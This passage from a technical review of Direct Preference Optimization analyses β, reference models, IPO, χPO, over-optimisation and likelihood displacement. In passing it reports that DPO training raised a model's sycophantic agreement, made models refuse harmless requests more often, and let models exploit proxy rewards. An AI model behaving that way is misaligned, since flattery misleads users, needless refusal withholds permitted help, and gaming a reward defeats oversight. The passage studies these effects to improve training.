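Without the weight, training simply maximises log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). This is a problem because a log-probability has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. Once the preferred response is fairly likely, nearly all further progress comes from making the dispreferred response less likely, and the loss pushes equally hard whether that response's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. DPO can also lower the dispreferred response's probability, but its push shrinks to about 1.3% of its starting strength by the time the margin reaches 5.

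Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make a language model degenerate. Their evidence is two summaries of Reddit posts that consist almost entirely of the word "when". The baseline that produced them raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. They attribute the failure to lowering probability without constraint, and they left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless.

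They call this baseline "unlikelihood", but it differs from the original method of that name. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) penalises an unwanted token of probability p with −log(1 − p), to stop models from repeating themselves. The derivative of this penalty with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the penalty's effect weakens as the token becomes rare. DPO's effect also weakens, but this depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference model.

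Two samples are weak evidence that the weight is essential. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the unweighted loss differently, by dividing the DPO loss by β and letting β go to zero. The weight then stays at 0.5 regardless of the gap between the log-ratios. Training with this loss was less stable than with any positive β, but it produced one of the best fits to held-out pairs. So removing the weight does not always ruin a model, and step size and training length probably matter too.

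### The first experiments

In the original 2023 tests, DPO outperformed PPO on the sentiment task. The 22 training runs for that task varied how conservative each method was, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each policy after every 100 training steps, so the comparison covers whole training runs, not just their end points.

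For summarisation, the researchers had only human preferences, collected on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and asked GPT-4 whether each output was better than a human-written summary. At sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, in the worst case to the level of the base GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from comparing them with the dispreferred ones.

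The same two policies then summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had trained on. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. DPO kept its lead over PPO, though both lost to the reference summaries most of the time.

The DPO paper's dialogue experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred responses. It did about as well as, or better than, a compute-intensive alternative that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The experiments included no real test against PPO. The researchers found a public PPO model trained on this dataset, but no prompt or temperature at which it beat the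 base Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in.

GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind these win rates, so the researchers checked its verdicts against those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The 95% interval would be about 52% to 64% if the judgments were independent, but it is somewhat wider because two people judged most comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% when they didn't, so the instructions changed which method it favored. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of individual comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%.

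Agreement at that level still allows bad mistakes. In one printed example, the question is what 7 plus 2 equals, and the dataset's preferred answer is 11. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose 11 as the direct and accurate answer.

None of these experiments measured harm separately. Although the dialogue data covers harmlessness, the researchers told GPT-4 to judge only which response was more helpful. Another printed sample shows the DPO model refusing to look up a businessman's home address, whereas the dataset's preferred response described his family's ranch. That is encouraging, but nobody counted how often the model refused or complied with such requests. GPT-J was the largest model in the tests, and the researchers listed testing larger ones as future work. They also noticed a slight decline late in the dialogue training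 and asked whether it was over-optimisation.

### What β changes

Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned β, using 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Later work shows that the choice matters a lot, and that β does more than set the strength of a penalty.

If 73% of labellers prefer y_w, the loss is lowest at a margin m of 1. The log-ratios of y_w and y_l must then differ by 10 at β = 0.1 and by 100 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, which is how β is usually interpreted. But β also multiplies the gradient, whose coefficient β σ(−m) starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. At the same learning rate, the policy with the smaller β therefore takes smaller steps, even though its log-ratios have to change more.

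Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and found that the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twenty-fold range of β. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values of β the policy stayed close to the reference model.

A simple model accounts for this pattern. Assume that a pair stops having any effect once its coefficient falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and the end of training. Setting β σ(−m) = τ and solving for the difference between the log-ratios gives

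Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the coefficient is under the tolerance from the start and training changes nothing. The difference is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. For τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, the formula gives a difference of about 464 at β = 0.00276, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. Most developers use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. This partly hides the effect until β becomes very small.

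The loss value also stops being a reliable guide, because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, by about 14 points. Dividing the loss by β removes the problem without moving the minimum. These numbers may not carry over to other settings, since they come from a single-author preprint that trained only small matrices added to models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But the scaling of the gradient follows from the formula, so a safety method that rescales the loss or changes β also changes the speed of training, and a fair comparison with plain DPO has to tune the learning rate for each method.

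In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured the benchmark score and how often the trained policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one.

| β | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 score | Mistral: preferred response likelier | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 score | Tulu 2: preferred response likelier |
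|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

The best β was well below the usual 0.1, but a slightly smaller value damaged the model. The implicit reward ordered 72% to 78% of pairs correctly at every β, but at β = 0.1 the policy still assigned a higher probability to the dispreferred response in about half of them. The previous section showed that a preferred safe answer can remain less likely than an unsafe one, and these figures suggest that this is common. Lowering β enough to correct this for most pairs made the models collapse or nearly collapse.

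More recent papers disagree on which value of β to use and on what β means. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests three values in an online method related to DPO and gets the best final results with the middle one, 0.03. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences, which is the opposite of the usual reading. The scaling of the gradient gives that view some support early in training. The paper also finds that two training runs that end at the same β can produce measurably different models if they reach it by different paths. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each pair instead of using a single value, and gets better results on chatbot benchmarks.

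### How response length enters the loss

The loss sums log-ratios over tokens, so longer responses have more terms to add up. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A preferred response of 500 tokens gains 5, a dispreferred one of 100 tokens gains 1, and at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.4. The loss has fallen although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If people tend to prefer longer answers, DPO may partly learn to favor length.

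Summing the log-ratio over tokens also makes it easy to reduce the loss on a long unsafe answer. If the answer has 500 tokens, lowering each token's log-probability by 0.02 relative to the reference model gives a log-ratio of −10, which adds 1 to the margin when β = 0.1. Each token is then only about 2% less likely, and a paraphrase of the answer may be as likely as before.

A common remedy is to divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, as Xu and colleagues did with their fixed pairs. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3 with β = 5, which for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning acts like a β of 0.001 without the division. In the first example above, division gives both responses a log-ratio of 0.01 per token, so the margin is zero. However, it also gives each token in a shorter response a larger coefficient. If the preferred response is a 20-token refusal and the dispreferred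 one is a 500-token unsafe answer, each token of the refusal gets 25 times the coefficient of each token of the unsafe answer.

Training software also cuts off sequences that exceed a maximum length. If an answer turns harmful only after the cutoff, the loss doesn't include the harmful part.

### Choosing the reference model

The responses in public datasets often come from a different model than the one being trained. If the supervised fine-tuned model that produced the data is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference model. If it isn't, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that instead, as they did with Pythia for the dialogue task. This narrows the gap between the reference model and the model that wrote the data. It also makes any unsafe response that annotators preferred more likely before DPO begins.

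During training, the reference model affects the gradient only through the weight on each preference pair. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the reference model as a way to weight data. They argue that starting the policy as a copy of the reference model wastes this ability, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. They train a policy with DPO or a similar method, then start again from the original model, using the trained one as the reference.

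Suppose the first round raised the preferred response's log-ratio 20 above the dispreferred one's. At β = 0.1, this pair starts the second round with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.881. If the first round instead left the preferred response's log-ratio 10 below the dispreferred one's, the pair starts with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.269. On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the second round improved scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about 2.5 points on average.

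The procedure favours pairs that the model found easy to learn. This makes sense if the difficult pairs are mostly mislabelled. If they include rare kinds of harm that the model failed to learn in the first round, the second round gives those harms less weight.

The reference can also be a separate, stronger model. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two such models and found that they helped only when they were similar to the policy, probably in architecture or pretraining data.

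### What the pairs teach

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO learns if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p_w and p_l. The policy with the lowest loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (p_w(y|x) / p_l(y|x))^(1/β)

and this holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model does. A response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 2 at β = 1 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1, before rescaling. If β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, π_ref and p_l cancel and the policy simply imitates the chosen responses.

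In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They explain that two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly where chosen responses are rare without much effect on the result. That may be true of average quality, but it's less reassuring for safety. Suppose an unsafe answer makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses in two datasets, but 20% of the rejected responses in the first and 2% in the second. At β = 1, the second dataset leaves the unsafe answer ten times as likely as the first does, before rescaling. If the answer is rare in both cases, this difference would hardly change an average score. In theory, a smaller β would make the answer negligible with either dataset, if training gets close to the minimum.

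For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that the rejected responses did matter, because a strong model's answers helped only when contrasted with a much weaker model's. They also report that further preference tuning improves performance up to a point, which differs by task, and then reduces it.

That contrast also made the model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with its user more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training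 on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone.

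## Why the reference model restrains DPO less than the derivation promises

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective averages over responses the policy generates, so it includes any new response the policy starts to produce. The DPO loss contains log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. A policy can therefore move far from the reference model without changing its DPO loss by shifting probability towards responses outside the dataset.

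### Answers that no pair contains

In the derivation's example, β = 1 and the reference model gives probability 0.5 to A (safe and helpful), 0.2 to B (unsafe, more detailed) and 0.3 to C (a refusal). If the dataset compares only A with B, a policy that gives C 90% of the time can have the same DPO loss as the optimal policy. Its average reward is 0.15 and its KL divergence is 0.81, so its value under the RLHF objective is −0.65, compared with 1.14 for the optimal policy and 0.9 for the unchanged reference model. Reinforcement learning would correct this policy, because most of its sampled answers would be C, and the log-ratio of 1.1 on each would lower the objective.

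Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that real datasets are nearly always in this position. If the log-ratio of every possible response to every prompt is an unknown, each preference pair constrains only the difference between two unknowns. There are far more unknowns than pairs, so many policies can reach the same minimum loss. In their smallest example, three responses start out equally likely and two of them have contradictory labels. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two the same probability, even if that probability is close to zero.

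They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem in which a response is a path through a tree, with three choices at each step. The network first learned to imitate three demonstrated paths and then trained on a single preference pair. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the preference data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The amount varied between repeated runs, as expected from a loss with many minima. The researchers chose a single pair, which is an extreme case, to exaggerate the shortage of data.

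DPO training starts at the reference model and changes parameters that all responses share, so a language model doesn't jump to an arbitrary minimum of the loss. Unlabelled answers that resemble preferred ones tend to gain probability too, which is how the model learns anything beyond its dataset. But if it generalises badly to a kind of answer that no pair contains, the loss doesn't change, so minimising it won't necessarily correct the error.

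### When one response always wins

β also controls less than it seems to for responses that are in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a prompt for which everyone prefers y to y′. As the derivation showed, no finite reward difference fits such labels best. The DPO loss on this pair therefore approaches its minimum of zero only as the probability of y′ approaches zero. This holds at β = 0.1 and at β = 100, because no margin is ever large enough.

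This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of them prefer y, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. What happens to y′ also happens to any response that never wins in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be common, because many responses appear only once in a small dataset.

In practice the margin grows slowly. If each pair had its own parameters, gradient descent would raise its margin m at a rate proportional to σ(−m), which is close to e^(−m) for large m. Each further unit of margin would then take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Early stopping and a shrinking learning rate therefore provide part of the limit on the policy's movement that the derivation attributes to β.

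RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite reward differences. If the reward difference between y and y′ is 3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y against y′ by e^(3/β), which is about 20 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 10. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a later paper on an online variant, also argues that DPO loses a source of regularisation when it drops the reward model.

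A test with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, illustrates the argument. The dataset had one label for each pair, with *a* preferred to both *b* and *c*, and *b* preferred to *c*. After 18,000 steps of DPO training, the model produced *a* with near certainty at every β tested.

### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is *Identity Preference Optimisation* (IPO). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF in effect maximises the average log-odds of winning a comparison, log(p/(1 − p)), which goes to infinity as p approaches 1. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself:

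E[P(y preferred to y′)] − β KL(π || π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed distribution μ

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty can always balance the gain. Write Δ for the log-ratio of y_w minus the log-ratio of y_l. The corresponding loss on pairs is then

L_IPO = E[(Δ − 1/(2β))²]

The factor of 2 arises because each pair enters the calculation twice, once with y_w first, where the label is 1 and the target for Δ is 1/β, and once with y_l first, where the label and target are both 0. The value that best fits both targets is 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, training moves Δ towards 5 and lowers it if it goes higher, whereas DPO never pushes a winning margin down.

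The difference is largest when preferences are nearly unanimous. The table gives Δ at the minimum of each loss, for a prompt with two responses, many labels and β = 0.1.

| Labels favouring the first response | Δ under DPO | Δ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

This protection has two drawbacks. IPO's target is the same for every single-label pair, however harmful the worse response is, and it may be too small to make the better response the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rearranges the loss to show that, at IPO's optimum, the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses equals the reference model's gap plus the target, 1/(2β). If the reference model gives the unsafe response a log-probability 20 higher than the safe one's,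 β must be below 0.025 for the optimum to favour the safe response.

IPO's optimum also depends on which responses are sampled as opponents, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* makes explicit. In the running example, the optimal gap between the log-ratios of B and A is 0.23/β if nearly all opponents are A, and 0.15/β if nearly all are C. DPO's optimum would be the same in both cases, as long as the pairs covered all three responses.

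IPO does not solve the problem of missing responses either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only when the sampling covers every response the policy can give, and their appendix contains a counterexample with one response missing. They do report a test in which β affected how IPO, but not DPO, treated an unobserved response. However, the two pairs they list for that test are a over b and b over a, so both losses depend only on the ratio of a to b and cannot by themselves explain the difference.

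Their tests had three or four possible responses and no language model. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained base models from eight open families on instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Models trained with IPO still gave helpful answers and rarely refused harmless requests, but they became only marginally safer. Models trained with DPO resisted harmful prompts far better, but they refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. The paper promotes a rival method, and its baselines ran at their default settings, so a smaller β might have improved IPO's result.

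In a further test on Llama 3.1, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing β in DPO did not predictably limit how far the policy drifted. At β = 0.01, answer quality collapsed so badly that the attack success rate was meaningless. Their own method penalizes each response's log-ratio separately, which addresses the objection about ratios, but only for responses in the dataset.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

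Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured over-optimisation in RLHF before DPO existed. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers, and a second reward model learned from its labels. They then tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

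and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The score rises at first, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid this decline. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that has no further effect on a pair once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained with each loss at seven values of β, treating these as different KL budgets because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, during and after a single pass through the data.

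For all three losses, win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With wide KL budgets, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, while their divergence kept growing. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and declined almost at once. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model, and at 6.9 billion parameters they showed little or no decline, as IPO's finite target would suggest.

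Gao and colleagues' curve fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula.

A developer would not notice the decline from the usual training measurements, because neither DPO's loss nor the share of pairs that its implicit reward orders correctly was closely related to the win rate. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, although the implicit rewards of weaker models followed length more closely than those of stronger models.

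The evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and small differences between settings mean little. The researchers found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the judge measured answer quality, not rare harms.

### χPO and the coverage of the data

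*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) blames over-optimisation on the KL penalty. It argues that a better algorithm might get more out of the same data, so over-optimisation might be avoidable even when the dataset covers few of the possible responses.

Suppose the reference model gives a response with probability p. In n pairs sampled from that model, the response appears about 2np times, so a rare response has a very uncertain reward. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log(1/p). For p = 10⁻⁶ this is only 13.8, although a dataset of 100,000 pairs will usually not contain the response at all. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Apart from a constant shift and scale, it equals the *coverage coefficient*

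C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

which is 1 for the reference model and a million for this policy.

χPO repeats the DPO derivation with the χ² divergence added to the KL penalty. Writing z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the only changes to the loss are that β(z + log z) replaces β log z and that a cap limits the margin. The KL part has to stay. With the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula that recovers their rewards from the policy then fails.

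The extra z has a large effect on rare responses. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁶, a mistaken reward scores it two points above all others, and β = 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of 0.998. Under the combined penalty, the response becomes only 18 times as likely as it was under the reference model, which is a probability of about 1 in 55,000.

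Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π′) log(N/δ) / n)

R is the largest possible reward, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, N is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee depends only on how well the data covers π′, a condition known as single-policy coverage. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

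The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a policy class that contains the optimum for the combined penalty. Public datasets with answers from other models violate the second assumption. The factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best β from the data. They also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which need not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

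For safety, χPO helps with answers that rarely appear in the data, but not with harmful answers that annotators like. The unsafe answer in the running example, B, has a reference probability of 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy under the combined penalty still gives it with probability 0.985.

### A supervised loss as a cautious opponent

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) achieves similar caution by letting an imaginary opponent choose the reward. The policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty. The opponent looks for a reward that fits the preference pairs but makes the policy do badly relative to a baseline, such as the dataset's preferred responses. If no comparison supports an answer, the opponent can lower that answer's reward without fitting the preference pairs any worse.

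This contest reduces to a single loss. Under mild conditions it doesn't matter which side chooses first, so fix the reward and let the policy respond. The best value it can reach is β log Z(x). Subtract the baseline's average reward, with each reward written as β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The log Z(x) terms cancel, which leaves −β E_base[log(π/π_ref)], where E_base is the average over the baseline's responses. The reference model is constant, so training only has to minimise

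L_DPO(π) − ηβ E_base[log π(y|x)]

where η sets the weight of the second term. That term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method *Regularized Preference Optimization* (RPO). They point out that β only rescales the DPO gradient of each pair, whereas the supervised term also changes its direction.

In one example, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only label prefers a to b. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probability of b approaches zero, no matter how the policy splits the remaining probability between a and c. The policy may therefore give c, the worst response, half the time. With −log π(a) added to the loss, the policy that minimizes it always gives a.

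RPO's guarantee has a form similar to χPO's. The shortfall against a comparison policy is of order C² √(K/n), where K measures the complexity of the reward class and C measures how well the dataset covers the comparison policy's responses. Huang and colleagues object that such guarantees require a convex policy class, meaning that tossing a coin to decide which of any two policies in the class answers gives another policy in the class. Language models of a fixed architecture don't generally form a convex class. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, DPO plus a supervised loss loses the single-policy guarantee.

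The added loss may still be useful. Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks for two series of 7-billion-parameter models, and the loss also counters likelihood displacement, which the next section covers. But it raises the probability of every baseline response, including any unsafe answers that annotators preferred.

### DPO against PPO

In the original 2023 experiments, DPO did better than PPO on sentiment and summaries, but there was no usable PPO model for dialogue. Because the two methods share an optimum under the derivation's assumptions, any lasting difference has to come from sampling, tuning, limited data or limited network capacity.

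Sampling gives PPO some protection that DPO lacks. Suppose again that the dataset compares only A with B, so the reward model must estimate C's reward without data on C. If the estimate is 1 instead of the true 0, the optimal policy produces C with probability 0.22 instead of 0.10. The KL penalty applies to C, so a moderate error has a moderate effect, whereas the DPO loss puts no limit on C's probability. A large error removes this advantage, which is how over-optimisation arises in RLHF. Huang and colleagues also cite a result that, for simple log-linear policies, PPO and DPO both need data that covers every policy in the class, so switching to PPO doesn't fix poor coverage.

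New labels on the policy's own answers help more. Huang and colleagues argue that online methods reduce over-optimisation because fresh feedback keeps improving the reward model, though collecting it is expensive. Online DPO benefits too, because once the policy starts giving C, new pairs contain C and the loss can correct it. Mistral got better results with online DPO than with fixed pairs, which fits this explanation. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from sampling, which DPO can adopt, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The benefit depends on the judge, since a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers wrongly will also mislabel the new pairs.

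Tuning can also determine which method does better in a comparison. In DPO, β changes both the size of the training steps and the optimum, so results at a single default value are little evidence of the best the method can do. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) remark in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the growing number of preference methods has left practitioners without clear guidance on which to use.

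With limited data, how RLHF and DPO compare depends on what each has to estimate. *Reward Model Learning Vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares them by the number of samples, the dimensions of the reward and policy classes, and the strength of regularisation. If a simple rule explains the labels, such as a preference for answers without insults, a small reward model can express it with few parameters. DPO has to express the same rule through the next-token probabilities of an entire language model, so it probably needs more preference pairs. RLHF's advantage is less obvious when the reward model is itself a large language model.

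The methods also differ when the network cannot represent the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO's result then depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. Suppose the network cannot separate B from C, so training always multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Labels follow the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, β is 1, and the data is unlimited. Nine pairs in ten compare A with B, and the rest compare A with C. A loses 68% of these comparisons, so DPO raises the probabilities of B and C, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.86. If nine pairs in ten compare A with C instead, DPO lowers both probabilities, and the average reward rises to 0.94.

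With the KL penalty subtracted, the two DPO policies have objective values of 0.79 and 0.87, both worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.90. A separate reward model could learn the correct rewards from either dataset. The best policy the same restricted network can represent would then reach 0.905, whichever pairs were more common.

Safety methods that add, remove or reweight preference pairs change these proportions. If the network cannot represent the optimal policy, this can change what DPO learns about helpfulness as well as safety, even when every label is correct.

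## When the preferred answer loses probability

In the earlier training-step example, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the dispreferred one gave a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same loss because the difference is still 5. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10, the dispreferred one 0.05 and all other responses together 0.85.

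| Log-ratios | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.693 |
| +2 and −3 | 0.739 | 0.0025 | 0.259 | 0.474 |
| −4 and −9 | 0.0018 | 0.000006 | 0.998 | 0.474 |

In the last row, the policy hardly ever gives either response that people compared. The probability those two responses lost has moved to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which ones.

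*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even though the loss also falls. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The preferred response often stays more likely than the dispreferred one throughout training, so checking which of the two is more likely won't reveal the problem.

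### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier papers reported this fall in probability and attributed it to limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples, long responses or the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers.

Their prompts each contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to answer "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" when the statement held that the end justifies the means, and "Yes", "Sure" or similar otherwise. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt at β = 0.1, repeated this with ten different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

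| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall in the preferred token | Opposed or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

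Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" a more likely response to statements it had just been trained to reject. After five steps, "Yes" was among the three tokens with the largest probability gains in all eight stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2B, where positive words reached the top three in at most three of the ten runs. A version of Gemma-2B without the supervised stage behaved more like OLMo, with "Yes" gaining 0.40 in seven of ten runs. The problem also occurred with IPO, where "Yes" had gained 0.50 in OLMo-1B after 25 steps.

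The rise of "Yes" was brief, though. In the DPO runs on OLMo-1B, the token "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90 in probability by step 25, leaving very little for other tokens. Gemma's "No" also recovered, and ended 0.84 above its starting probability. So the experiment shows that the loss can fall while the model moves towards the opposite answer, but not that the model stays there. The early phase may still be the relevant one in practice, because a normal DPO run trains on each pair only once or a few times.

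### Why similar answers drag each other down

This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. Its last layer holds a vector W_z for every token z, called the token's *unembedding*. The rest of the network turns the text so far into another vector, the *hidden embedding* h. The score of token z is the inner product of W_z and h, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

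A DPO step on one-token answers moves the hidden state h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the unembedding of the preferred token minus that of the dispreferred one. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding has a positive dot product with that direction.

Suppose each word's vector has only two dimensions, negativity and plainness. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). The vector from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity because "Never" is the more negative word. Adding this vector to h changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. If the three words started with probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, they end with 0.42, 0.004 and 0.58. The loss has fallen because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

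Razin and colleagues show that the push against the preferred token grows with

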